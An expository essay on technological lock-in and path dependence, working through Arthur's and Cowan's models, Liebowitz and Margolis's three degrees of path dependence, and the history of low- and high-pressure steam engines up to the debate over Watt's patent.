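# Can a technology get stuck on an early design? The historical evidence

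## What it means for a technology to be stuck on an early design

Since the 1980s, a number of economists and historians have argued that technologies sometimes keep an early design for decades after engineers could have built something better. The usual examples are the low-pressure steam engine, the light-water nuclear reactor (which uses ordinary water both to carry off heat and to slow neutrons) and the QWERTY keyboard. Critics answer that such examples usually fail on inspection, because the rejected design was no better, nobody could have known it was better, or switching would have cost more than it brought in.

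The early steam engine shows that a technology can keep the same basic design for decades and still improve, so describing it as "stuck" can be misleading. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of British mines from 1712, was the standard for about sixty years, until James Watt's came on the market. *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories*, by the economic historian Nuvolari, reports that Newcomen engines of the early eighteenth century burned 20 to 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and that Watt's low-pressure engines later burned 10 to 15. In between, John Smeaton's version of the Newcomen engine, from the 1770s, burned 17.

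The steam engine was stuck for those sixty years only if three conditions all held. Someone in, say, 1740 must have been able to build Watt's engine with the metalworking of the day. The saving in coal must have mattered to the buyers, many of whom owned collieries and could burn coal they could not sell. And something other than ignorance or expense must have stood in the way. The fact that an old design lasted a long time and a better one followed does not show whether any of these conditions held.

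### Designs, dominant designs and paradigms

A design here means the basic arrangement and working principle that engineers take as given while they improve the details. Where the details begin is a matter of judgement, so a claim that an industry is stuck means little unless it specifies the level of description. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, point out that at the finest level no two artefacts are the same, and at the coarsest all of them are. Their example is the car engine. William Abernathy, a historian of the car industry, dated the victory of internal combustion over steam and electric motors to 1902, and the victory of the V-8 arrangement of cylinders to the 1930s. The 1902 contest was between ways of producing motive power, whereas the V-8 beat other versions of the combustion engine. Similarly, Watt's engine is a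 new design if we look at where the steam condenses (in a separate vessel instead of in the cylinder), but an improved old one if we look only at steam pressure.

Abernathy and his colleague James Utterback used the term "dominant design" for a design that nearly all producers and buyers of a product have settled on. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes how an industry reaches one in three phases. In the "fluid" phase, firms try many versions of a product, using skilled workers and general-purpose equipment, because neither they nor their customers yet know what the product is for. In the "transitional" phase, one version becomes stable enough to sell in volume. In the "specific" phase, firms compete on price and build large plants around the settled product. Utterback's examples include the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and the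 standardised diesel locomotive. By then, a small change in the product may force changes all along the production line, so it needs a large benefit to justify it, but the likely benefit is often marginal.

Scholars disagree about how to recognise a dominant design. Abernathy required almost complete diffusion through the industry. In 1990, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman required more than half of new sales or installations over at least four years, and argued that one can identify a dominant design only in retrospect. Researchers disagree even more about why one design wins, and Murmann and Frenken sort their explanations into five: it best balanced what users wanted; its early lead made it cheaper to produce; users gained from having what others had; its makers outmanoeuvred their rivals through licensing, pricing and alliances; or firms, governments and professional bodies negotiated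 it. Only the first explanation implies that the design won on merit. Under the other four, either a good or a poor design could win, so dominance alone doesn't show whether a design is good.

Where engineers habitually look for improvements matters as much as what buyers choose. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. A technological paradigm is a shared model of how to solve a class of technical problems, based on chosen scientific principles and materials. It includes rules of thumb about where to look next, and Dosi stressed that these cover "the directions of technological change to pursue and those to neglect" (quoted in Nuvolari). A technological trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm. In aircraft engineering, for instance, progress means a better trade-off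 among wing loading, take-off weight, speed and range.

A technology can get stuck when engineers neglect a better direction of development. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes technical learning as local and cumulative, with engineers mostly exploring close to the techniques already in use and building on what they learned last time. A direction that nobody pursues therefore yields no results, and the lack of results becomes a reason to keep neglecting it. Engineers can also neglect a direction out of sound judgement, and most neglected directions presumably deserve it. The idea of a technological paradigm explains how engineers could overlook a better design, but it doesn't show that they did.

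### What can hold a design in place

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to the coal tramways near Newcastle where George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. Puffert argues that the standard gauge would probably be different today if Stephenson had worked at almost any other mine. This is an example of path dependence, in which an outcome depends on earlier events and not only on the merits of the options.

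The gauge spread through increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a design becomes more worthwhile to choose as more people choose it. Each line that a company laid to Stephenson's gauge made it a better choice for the next company. These returns came from a network effect, where a product is worth more to each user when others use it too. A railway gains from sharing its neighbours' gauge because trains can run through from one line to the other. Increasing returns can also come from learning by doing, where cost falls or performance rises as firms build and use more units. Utterback cites light bulbs, colour televisions and aircraft, whose unit costs fell as total production grew. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, add that know-how, unlike a pair of shoes, does not wear out with use, so whoever has paid to acquire it can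 keep applying it on a larger scale.

Costs also keep a design in use. A sunk cost is money already spent that changing the design will not recover. It makes sense for a railway to keep running an obsolete locomotive while its fuel, crew and repairs cost less than buying and running a new one. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the locomotive wears out. The gauge has outlasted every piece of equipment that Stephenson's contemporaries built, because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit what remains. To change gauge, a railway must pay a switching cost, which is the cost of moving to another design, including retraining and lost compatibility. Spain's tracks have a different gauge from France's. Converting them was estimated to cost 5 billion dollars, and Spain did not do it.

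Lock-in is the state in which users or developers no longer move to another design, even if it would have served them better. Railway engineers are locked in if they would choose a broader gauge when starting from scratch but don't think conversion is worth the money. Brian Arthur and Paul David, the economists who popularized the term, meant a stable outcome that the people inside it have no reason to leave. In that sense, an inefficient lock-in has no easy remedy. Their critics have tended to read the term as an accusation that markets leave correctable mistakes in place. The broad sense used here leaves open whether anyone could have done better.

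### Old designs that users keep and new ones that nobody builds

Saying that an industry is stuck on an early design can mean either that users keep the design although a better one is on sale, or that nobody develops a better design although one is feasible. The QWERTY story is an example of the first, because an alternative keyboard existed and typists did not adopt it. The Newcomen engine can only be an example of the second, because before Watt there was no better engine to buy.

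The evidence needed to show that a technology is stuck depends on whether the better design exists. If both designs exist, researchers can test them side by side, ask users what switching would cost them and check whether the benefits would outweigh that cost. If the better design was never developed, its quality is a conjecture. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis dismissed arguments of the second kind as hypothetical. They observed that anyone can claim an abandoned technology would have overtaken the winner after a century of equal investment, and that nobody can refute the claim or give a real example of it. They also noted that what counts as "superior" depends on what people know, which depends in turn on which design they have been working on.

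The claim that an undeveloped design would have done better is hard to test, but it is not empty. David argued in the 1980s that lock-in is sometimes interesting precisely because it comes too early, before anyone knows how the options would turn out. Sometimes the claim can be tested later. Engineers in another country or trade may take up the neglected design, or a later generation may return to it with money. Their results can then be compared with what the design's supporters promised. The comparison is imperfect because the later engineers have better materials and tools than the people who passed the design over.

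### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence, mainly to stop their colleagues from confusing weak claims with strong ones. They illustrated the degrees with two incompatible home video formats, Sony's Beta and JVC's VHS, of which VHS won. If the two were equally good and VHS won by luck, the early accident had lasting effects but left nobody worse off, which is first-degree path dependence. If Beta proved better in the end, for reasons no buyer could have foreseen while VHS was taking the market, buyers may regret the result, but they chose as well as they could. That is second-degree path dependence. Third-degree path dependence requires a stronger claim, for example that most buyers preferred Beta from the start but bought VHS to be compatible, unaware that others also preferred Beta.

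At a time *t*₀, somebody chooses an action *a*₀ from a set of possible actions, and *a*₀ affects which choices remain open later. Each action is measured by the present value of its net benefits to society, which is all gains minus all costs, with later gains and costs counting for less.

| Degree | Was another action better than *a*₀? | Did people know it at *t*₀? |
|---|---|---|
| First | No | Does not arise |
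| Second | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes, and they still took *a*₀ |

Only the third degree should count as a failure, because markets, governments and committees can act only on what somebody knows, and acting has its own costs. If no one could have known that another design was better, no arrangement would have picked it. If everyone knew, but bringing all the users together would have cost more than the gain, it was cheaper to keep the existing design. The third degree covers what remains, which the economist Oliver Williamson's term describes as remediable inefficiency: a worse outcome that could have been avoided, at a cost below the gain, with what was known at the time. Under this standard, anyone who claims a failure has to name a feasible way of reaching the better outcome and count the cost of getting there. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that nobody had yet documented a convincing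 case in which market activity sustained such an error.

Puffert accepts that the test is useful for deciding whether a government should step in, but thinks it much less useful for understanding how technologies develop. He has a point, because a choice that was reasonable in 1830 can impose large costs for two centuries, and classing it as second-degree does not reduce them. He also objects that the three degrees leave out the firms that win and lose when one format drives out another. A technology can therefore be stuck on an early design because of a mistake that nobody could have foreseen and that is now too expensive to undo, though this is not a failure in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

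### Four questions for any case

Anyone who says that a technology is or was stuck has to answer four questions.

1. Was the alternative available at the time?
2. Was it better, by what measure and for whom?
3. What kept it out?
4. Would changing have cost less than it gained?

It is easy to show that an alternative railway gauge was available, because Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. It is harder when a design existed only on paper. Cimoli and Dosi stress that a firm may know all about a better technique, and even have the blueprints, and still be unable to make it work, much as two cooks can make different dinners from the same recipe. A patent or a prototype is therefore weak evidence that a design was available.

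The history of video recorders shows why a claim that one design is better must specify by what measure and for whom. Liebowitz and Margolis found that *Consumer Reports* had judged the VHS picture better twice, Beta's better once, and the two equal once, although many people remember Beta as the better format. The clear difference was the cassette. Sony's was the size of a paperback and recorded for an hour, while JVC's was larger and held two hours, enough for a film. Beta had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but by the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling it there by more than two to one. The format that was better for the ordinary buyer won despite its late start. This refutes the claim that the inferior format won, but it does not rule out path dependence. Puffert cites work by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors moved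 to VHS partly because they saw others moving.

Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger candidate for a technology that was really stuck. They stayed in service until the middle of the twentieth century, although larger ones were possible. This was partly because collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways to haul even antiquated ones at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. The historian Peter Scott calculated that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent a year. Va Nee Van Vleck had earlier defended the small wagons, arguing that they spared coal users expensive road haulage. Scott found that few users benefited from small deliveries, and Puffert traces Van Vleck's lower estimate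 of the savings largely to an assumption that ownership and regulation would stay as they were.

Whether the gains from changing would have exceeded the costs therefore depends on what one treats as changeable. New wagons did not pay for a railway company bound by existing law, but they did for the country as a whole, and the old wagons disappeared soon after the state took over both the mines and the railways. However, the country would have had to change the law and the ownership first. Scott did not estimate what that would have cost, so the case remains open by Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

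## Theory: how a worse design can win and stay

Britain's coal wagons stayed small partly because of who owned them and what the law required, but a market can keep a worse design without either obstacle. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gave the first version of a model in which buyers know the facts, choose sensibly and may buy anything on sale, yet the worse of two designs can still take over. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals turned it down over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

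In the 1890s Alfred Marshall asked what happens when several competing firms can all produce more cheaply as they grow. One firm should end up with the whole market, but Marshall could not work out which, except that it would be one that got off to a good start. Arthur approached this problem by following buyers one by one and treating their order of arrival as random.

### Two designs and two types of buyer

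Two designs, A and B, compete to replace an outmoded one. Buyers choose one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, so nobody can put off the choice. There are two equally common types of buyer. Type R naturally prefers A, and type S prefers B. Later improvements to a design do not reach machines already bought. Nobody owns either design.

A buyer's payoff from a design is a base value plus a term that grows with the number of past buyers of that design, *nA* for A and *nB* for B.

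| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *aR* + *r* × *nA* | *bR* + *r* × *nB* |
| Type S | *aS* + *s* × *nA* | *bS* + *s* × *nB* |

For type R, *aR* is larger than *bR*, and for type S, *bS* is larger than *aS*. When *r* and *s* are positive, the designs have increasing returns to adoption.

Write *d* for A's lead, *nA* − *nB*. A type R buyer gives up A when *bR* + *r* × *nB* exceeds *aR* + *r* × *nA*, which rearranges to

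*d* < −(*aR* − *bR*) / *r*

and a type S buyer gives up B when

*d* > (*bS* − *aS*) / *s*

Each threshold is the strength of the buyer's preference divided by the value of one more past adoption. Between the two thresholds, buyers choose the design they prefer, so A's lead rises by one when an R arrives and falls by one when an S arrives, like a running score of coin tosses. Beyond either threshold, both types buy the leading design. Each purchase widens the lead, so no later buyer has a reason to choose the other design.

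With diminishing returns, where *r* and *s* are negative, the leading technology becomes less attractive as it spreads. Buyers turn to the other one, and the market settles at equal shares regardless of the order in which buyers arrive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites.

### A worked example

Suppose type R buyers value A at 10 and B at 9, type S buyers value A at 8 and B at 11, and each earlier adoption of a design adds 0.5 to its value. Type R buyers choose B when it leads by more than 1 / 0.5 = 2 adoptions, and type S buyers choose A when it leads by more than 3 / 0.5 = 6. Leads are whole numbers, and a buyer who finds the two designs equal takes their natural favourite, so B locks in when it leads by 3 and A when it leads by 7.

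One of the two will eventually happen with probability one. The weakest position from which A can still win is two behind, and nine type R buyers in a row would take it from there to a lead of seven. Any nine arrivals have a 1 in 512 chance of being such a run, so the chance that the market is still open after *k* blocks of nine is at most (511/512)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. An endless alternation of R and S would keep the market open, but its probability is zero.

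Let *p*(*d*) be the chance that A wins when its lead is *d*. The next buyer is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so *p*(*d*) is the average of *p*(*d* − 1) and *p*(*d* + 1). This means *p* must rise in equal steps, from 0 at *d* = −3 to 1 at *d* = 7. The market starts at *d* = 0, which is three of the ten steps up, so A wins 30% of the time. The contest lasts 21 buyers on average.

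Yet A is the worse design on average, with a base value of 9 across the two types, against 10 for B. An observer who knew every payoff could predict that one design would take the market, and that it would more likely be B, but could not be sure which, because that depends on who happens to need a machine first. Arthur calls such circumstances "historical small events", meaning events too minor for the observer to know about.

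The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Once a hundred people have bought A, the next buyer gets 59 on average; had they all bought B, the next would get 60. Because both designs improve at the same rate, every later buyer also loses one unit, but that unit is a shrinking share of the payoff. The subsidy needed to undo the mistake, however, grows with A's lead. When A leads by 7, a little over half a unit would bring a type S buyer back to B. When A leads by 100, it takes more than 47.

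*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that solves the model as a gambler's ruin problem, gives the formula for A's chance of winning when the two types of buyer are not equally common. If 60% of buyers are type S, A's chance drops to about 4%. If 60% are type R, it rises to about 72%, although B is still better on average (9.8 against 9.2) because type S buyers' preference for B is three times as strong as type R buyers' mild preference for A.

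Arthur thought a different case was the most common in practice, in which a design suits the conditions of its day and the conditions then change. In the model, this is a run of type R buyers followed only by type S buyers. After seven R buyers, every S buyer chooses A, although all the S buyers would have been better off if the market had started with B. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system, which engineers chose for sound reasons at the time.

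### When every buyer is the same

Lock-in to the worse design doesn't require chance. Arthur's 1989 paper illustrates this with a table of payoffs for a market of identical buyers.

| Earlier adoptions of the design | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first buyer takes A, because A gives 10 and B gives 4. Every later buyer would get at least 10 from A and still only 4 from B, so B never gets a user. The hundred-and-first buyer receives 20 from A and would have received 34 from B if the earlier buyers had chosen B. This loss grows with every purchase, because B would have improved three times as fast. The order of arrival makes no difference, so the table illustrates lock-in without path dependence, as Arthur pointed out.

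### Choosing without knowing the payoffs

In Arthur's model, buyers know what each design is worth when they choose. In a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, they have to learn a design's worth by trying it. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. Hudja and Woods, in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, compare it to a gambler's choice among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull earns money and teaches the gambler about that machine, but not about the others.

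A small example shows how a sensible planner can abandon the better design. The planner knows that design A succeeds half the time. Design B succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time, and the planner thinks the two rates are equally likely. A success one trial later is worth nine-tenths as much as a success now. The best policy is to try B first, because it might be better, and to abandon it permanently once its failures outnumber its successes by two. At that point the planner puts the chance that B is the better design at about 16%, which is too low to justify more trials.

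If B is the better design, this policy still abandons it about 18% of the time. (The chance that a design with a 70% success rate ever has one more failure than successes is 0.3/0.7, and the chance that it ever has two more is the square of that.) The planner then uses A forever and gets no more evidence about B. The opposite mistake of keeping a bad B cannot last, because B keeps failing until the planner drops it.

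Separate buyers would do worse than the planner. A buyer who makes only one trial, and cares only about its result, has no reason to try a design that looks worse so that others can learn from it. If every buyer in the example chose this way, and took B whenever the two designs looked equal, they would abandon B as soon as its failures outnumbered its successes by one. This would happen to a good B 43% of the time. In Cowan's model, each trial also improves the design through learning by doing, so a design that nobody tries falls further behind.

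Liebowitz and Margolis treat Cowan's model as a case of remediable inefficiency, because a planner who counted the value of experiments could improve on the market. Such a planner would reduce the chance of ending up with the worse design from 43% to 18%. The remaining 18% is not remediable, because in those cases the planner made the best choice on the evidence and it still led to the worse design.

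### Waiting for others to switch

In models of network effects, a buyer's payoff depends on what later buyers choose as well as what earlier buyers chose. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this in 1985 for an industry deciding whether to leave an old standard for a new one. Suppose there are two firms. If both stay, each gets 3; if both switch, each gets 5; if only one switches, it gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both firms know these payoffs, the first to choose will switch, because it knows the second will follow to get 5 instead of 2.

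Now suppose that neither firm knows whether the other likes the new standard enough to follow. A firm that puts the chance of being followed at *q* expects a payoff of 5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) from moving first, which beats the 3 it gets from staying only if *q* is above one half. If each firm puts the chance at 40%, neither moves, even if both would gain from switching together. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Because it comes from uncertainty about the other firm, an industry association or a binding promise might cure it.

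In Katz and Shapiro (1985), *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, firms sell competing products to customers who have to guess how large each network will become. Customers will pay more for the product they expect to dominate, which leads it to dominate. The same market can therefore have several outcomes, each fulfilling the expectations that produced it. The size of a network depends on which products are compatible. Several makes of personal computer could run the same programs under the CP/M operating system, so a buyer of any of them gained from the sales of all. Quadraphonic records made for one type of player could not be used on players with a different technology, so each system's network included only its own users. Compatibility lets a small maker survive beside a large one, and it shifts lock-in from a particular machine to whatever the machines have in common.

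Liebowitz and Margolis (1996), in *Should Technology Choice Be a Concern of Antitrust Policy?*, object that the broad concept of a network effect covers almost everything. Keen cooks, for instance, find good ingredients more easily as more people take up cooking. Some network effects are harmful, as when more drivers clog a road. They reserve the term "network externality" for cases in which the market fails to make good use of a network effect, and doubt that there are many.

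### Improving one part at a time

The mechanisms so far involve many users, but a single firm can also get stuck because of how its engineers look for improvements. For example, an aircraft with a wooden frame and a small engine might score 5 on some overall measure of performance. A large engine shakes the wooden frame apart, and the score falls to 3. With a metal frame, the small engine can barely lift the aircraft, and the score falls to 4. Making both changes together gives a score of 9. Engineers who change one part at a time and keep only what works better will try each change, reject it because it lowers the score, and stay at 5.

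The wooden aircraft is what mathematicians call a local optimum, a design that no single change improves. The number of local optima depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. A machine with ten parts, each available in two versions, has 1,024 possible designs. If the parts act independently, improving one part at a time always leads to the best design. At the other extreme, changing one part unpredictably changes the effect of all the others. Each design then has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than the ten designs that differ from it by one part, so there are about 93 local optima, and the one engineers end up with depends on the design they started from.

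This gives a mechanism for Cimoli and Dosi's observation that engineers explore close to the techniques they already use. Engineers can get past this by accepting a worse machine for a while or by changing several parts together, but both approaches cost money and may not work. Arthur noticed the same shortsightedness in his market, where buyers explore the two designs together through their purchases. He called the process "greedy" because each buyer takes the best option available and nobody invests in a design whose benefits would come only later.

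### If returns level off

Arthur's model assumes that payoffs grow in a straight line without limit, but the gains from most learning level off. Suppose the bonus in the worked example stops growing at 10, after 20 adoptions. A type S buyer then gets at most 18 from A, and B matches that once it has 14 users. A type R buyer gets at most 19 from B, and A matches that once it has 18 users. If both designs reach those numbers before either has locked in, each type buys its own favourite from then on and the two designs share the market permanently.

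When the gains from further adoption run out, lock-in depends on early competition. A design that falls behind while it has only a handful of users is still shut out, but one that has become reasonably mature survives. Arthur acknowledged that exclusion is no longer certain under these conditions. The argument for lock-in is therefore strongest where learning continues for a long time or where, as with railway gauges, the benefit comes from compatibility.

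### If somebody owns the better design

Liebowitz and Margolis's main objection to the payoff table is that it leaves out anyone who could profit from B's potential. They compare A and B to two towns where firms become more productive as neighbours arrive. Nobody wants to settle first, but a landowner can offer early arrivals low rents and recover the cost from later ones. A patent holder can do the same with a technology.

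This argument is powerful when applied to the table. If A is still unused, the owner of B must pay the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, then make only token payments until B has thirty users, for a total of a little over 90. From then on B is worth more than A's starting value of 10, so the owner can charge for the difference and be in profit soon after the fiftieth buyer. If A also has an owner, the two can bid against each other. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with a hundred buyers the owner of A could profitably offer up to 1,450 in inducements and the owner of B up to 2,090. The table's rows add up to 1,750 for B, which narrows the gap, but B's owner could still outbid A's. Video recorders fit the argument. Both formats had owners who sought out partners, and VHS overtook Beta within months of the American firm RCA starting to sell VHS recorders.

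Arthur had already restricted the model to technologies open to everyone. A footnote in the 1983 paper excludes patentable techniques, proprietary methods and trade secrets because their owners can set a price. The objection therefore narrows the cases the model covers but doesn't show a fault in it. Many important cases remain, because nobody owns a track gauge or a side of the road, and a patent on one device seldom covers a whole approach to a problem or lasts until the approach matures.

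Ownership can also help the worse design win. In the two-type example, suppose that A has an owner and B does not. Even if the first seven buyers are all type S, the owner of A can win them over with payments of 3, 2.5, 2 and so on down to a token sum, about 10.5 in all. The worse design then wins every time instead of 30% of the time. If only B had an owner, about 1.5 would be enough to guarantee the better result. Katz and Shapiro's 1986 follow-up paper also found that a design with a sponsor can beat a better one without. History still matters when firms set prices strategically. *Generalized urn schemes and technological dynamics* (Dosi, 1994) includes such a case among models in which the next buyer's choice depends on current market shares, and in these models the starting point affects which final shares are possible.

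An owner also has to know that the design is worth subsidising. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that anyone who knows this can make money by promoting the design, which should limit how often avoidable errors last. Their argument doesn't apply to the errors in Cowan's model, where people don't know B's merits and don't find out because nobody is using it.

### If buyers look ahead

Whether foresight can keep a worse design from winning depends on what buyers gain from later buyers. Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis that payoffs in his table depend only on the number of earlier buyers. In that case, knowing the future does not make B more attractive to the first buyer, who would get 4 and never share in the later gains. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a buyer who understood the table would instead let others go first, and if everyone did that, neither design would ever start. Arthur avoids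 the problem by having each buyer's old machine wear out at a fixed time.

Looking ahead matters much more when every user's payoff rises as others join, as with a telephone or a video format. With a hundred buyers who all know the table, everyone choosing B is a stable outcome, since nobody gains by leaving. Everyone choosing A is also stable, because anyone who switched to B alone would get 4. Farrell and Saloner's reasoning favours B when people choose in turn and each is sure that the others have the same preferences. Without that certainty, buyers have to guess about each other. Arthur thought such guesses would usually make the market tip faster, since a belief about which design will prevail can be self-fulfilling even with little basis. *Technology adoption with forward looking agents*, by Garcia and Colla, presents a model in which each generation weighs the users already on a network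 against those it expects to join. Economists have run laboratory markets to study how real people form these expectations.

### Possibility and frequency

Arthur's model is a counterexample to the idea that the design buyers choose must be the better one. When returns increase with adoption, the same buyers with the same tastes could have ended up with the other design. The fact that drivers chose petrol engines over steam engines for cars therefore doesn't prove that petrol engines were better.

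The theory cannot establish how often the worse design wins. The 30% in the worked example depends on the numbers chosen for it, and modest changes in the mix of buyers moved it to 4% or 72%. Estimating the frequency would require measuring preferences, learning rates and arrival orders across a fair sample of real technologies, including those whose rivals vanished early. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the theory shows only that a worse design can win, and that the rest is a matter of evidence. David, whose *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the keyboard a famous example, believed there were many more cases like it but did not try to count them.

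Arthur argued that if increasing returns are common, the past should contain a "fossil record" of abandoned designs that were as good as the winners, or would have become better with equal development. The steam car was his leading candidate. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were briefly ahead of the steam cars of the day. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional car's and cost no more in fuel. This is evidence that steam might have kept pace, but the study's engineers had seventy years of extra knowledge, and it leaves open whether steam would have been better or what its development would have cost. Arthur's purest example is the clock. Some early clocks, including one in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, until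 clockwise became the convention around 1550. Neither direction tells the time any better, so this path dependence left nobody worse off.

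## Case history: low-pressure and high-pressure steam engines

Stationary steam engines left a better record than the steam car, which lost its market before anyone could find out how good it might have become. Two designs ran side by side in Britain for more than thirty years, and the owners of one of them published how much coal it burned. By the late 1830s, the high-pressure engines that drained Cornwall's mines did the same pumping as James Watt's low-pressure engine using less than half the coal. Lancashire's cotton mills kept buying Watt's design until the 1840s.

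Historians disagree about whether Watt's patent kept high-pressure engines off the market before 1800. They also disagree about why so many buyers still chose low-pressure engines afterwards, when anyone could build high-pressure ones.

### How the engines used their steam

Air pressure drove the Newcomen engine. A heavy beam rocked on a pivot, with the mine's pump rods hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up its cylinder while steam, at about the pressure of the air outside, filled the space below. A valve then closed and a jet of cold water condensed the steam. This left a partial vacuum, so the air pushed the piston down and the beam raised the rods. The jet also chilled the cylinder, and reheating it with the next charge of steam used much of the coal. Air presses with only about 15 pounds on every square inch, so builders who wanted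 more power had to make wider cylinders.

John Smeaton got the best performance out of this arrangement. According to Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004), Smeaton surveyed the engines around Newcastle in 1769, when the average Newcomen engine had a duty of 5.59 million, meaning that it raised 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. He then built an experimental engine at home and changed one part at a time. His full-size engine of 1772 reached a duty of 9.45 million. A Newcastle bushel weighed 84 pounds and one horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, so the two duties are equivalent to about 30 and 17.6 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. These figures are consistent with the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimates of 20 to 30 and 17.

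Smeaton had found roughly the best engine that could be reached by changing one thing at a time. Watt began the same way in the 1760s, while repairing the University of Glasgow's model Newcomen engine. He tried a wooden cylinder, and he tried spraying in only enough cold water to condense the steam. Keeping the cylinder hot saved steam but reduced power, because water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum and the resulting vapour weakened the vacuum. Adjusting the existing parts could not resolve this conflict. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to press on the piston. These changes cut coal use to 10 to 15 pounds.

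The Newcomen engine was probably not stuck in any strong sense during the half-century before 1765. Watt needed years to build a full-size engine, and John Wilkinson's new machine for boring cylinders, available from 1774, helped him greatly. But Nuvolari quotes the economist Frederic Scherer's view that Watt's engine could have had at least moderate success without the machine, because Newcomen's method of sealing the piston with a layer of water would have been good enough. Metalworking was therefore not an absolute barrier. Engineers lacked Watt's idea, and part of the physics behind it was recent. William Cullen, a professor at Glasgow, published the observation about water boiling in a vacuum only in 1756.

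Newcomen's and Watt's engines both got most of their force from the vacuum left by condensing steam. Around 1800 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built engines in which steam at several times atmospheric pressure pushed the piston and then escaped into the open air. These "puffers" needed no condenser, air pump or beam, so they were small and cheap, which later made them ideal for railways. But they burned about 25 percent more coal than Watt's engines, so high pressure did not save fuel by itself.

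The saving came from letting the steam expand. Suppose that friction and the imperfect vacuum use up 5 pounds per square inch, a third of atmospheric pressure and the upper end of Newcomen's own allowance. A low-pressure engine that fills its cylinder with steam at 15 pounds then has 10 left for useful work. If it shuts off the steam after a quarter of the stroke, the steam inside keeps pushing as it expands, and its average pressure over the whole stroke is 15 × ¼ × (1 + ln 4), or about 9 pounds, which leaves 4 after losses. The engine does 40 percent of the work with a quarter of the steam, but it needs a cylinder two and a half times as large to do the same work as before.

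Now start with steam at 55 pounds, which is 40 above the pressure of the air and about what Cornish boilers supplied. The same early cut-off gives an average of 33 pounds and a useful 28. The engine takes in slightly less steam by weight than the low-pressure engine that fills its cylinder, and does nearly three times the work. Boiling water at the higher pressure takes hardly any more coal. (Real steam cools as it expands, so actual engines gained less than this.)

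In the early 1810s Trevithick and Arthur Woolf, another Cornish engineer, combined high-pressure steam, expansion and Watt's condenser. Trevithick's version looked much like a Watt engine with a new kind of boiler, shaped like a long cylinder. Woolf built a compound engine, which expanded the steam in two cylinders, one after the other. Nobody could explain why these engines did so well until the 1850s, when physicists worked out that an engine turns heat into work and does so more efficiently over a wider temperature range.

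Von Tunzelmann estimates that high-pressure engines in 1850 used about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. His series falls from 30 pounds to 5, but it mixes engines that did different kinds of work. For 1840, Nuvolari gives 2 pounds for Cornish mine pumps, 5 for waterworks, 10 for ships and 12 for Manchester mill engines. A pump can tolerate a jerky stroke, but a mill engine has to turn a shaft smoothly. A fair comparison of designs therefore has to look at engines doing the same work.

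### Did Watt's patent hold back high pressure?

Watt patented his condenser in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. The patent described principles rather than a particular machine. In a later dispute, Watt claimed that it covered six inventions, including the closed cylinder and the use of steam to press on the piston. If the courts accepted that reading, nobody could sell any high-pressure engine without his consent.

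*Against Intellectual Monopoly* (Boldrin and Levine, 2008) opens with Watt's patent as an example of a harmful one. Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent ran, and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it. Fuel efficiency hardly changed during the patent, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. By 1804, Trevithick, Woolf and William Bull were all offering improvements, which Boldrin and Levine believe they had held back for fear of a lawsuit. Jonathan Hornblower had built an engine that expanded its steam in two cylinders but needed Watt's condenser, and Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton defeated him in court.

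The dates fit this story less well than they first appear to. The fivefold gain, led by Cornish engineers, began ten years after the patent lapsed. Lancashire was equally free of the patent after 1800 but kept using low-pressure engines for another forty years. Demand for power was also growing fast, so the number of engines would have risen after 1800 under any patent law.

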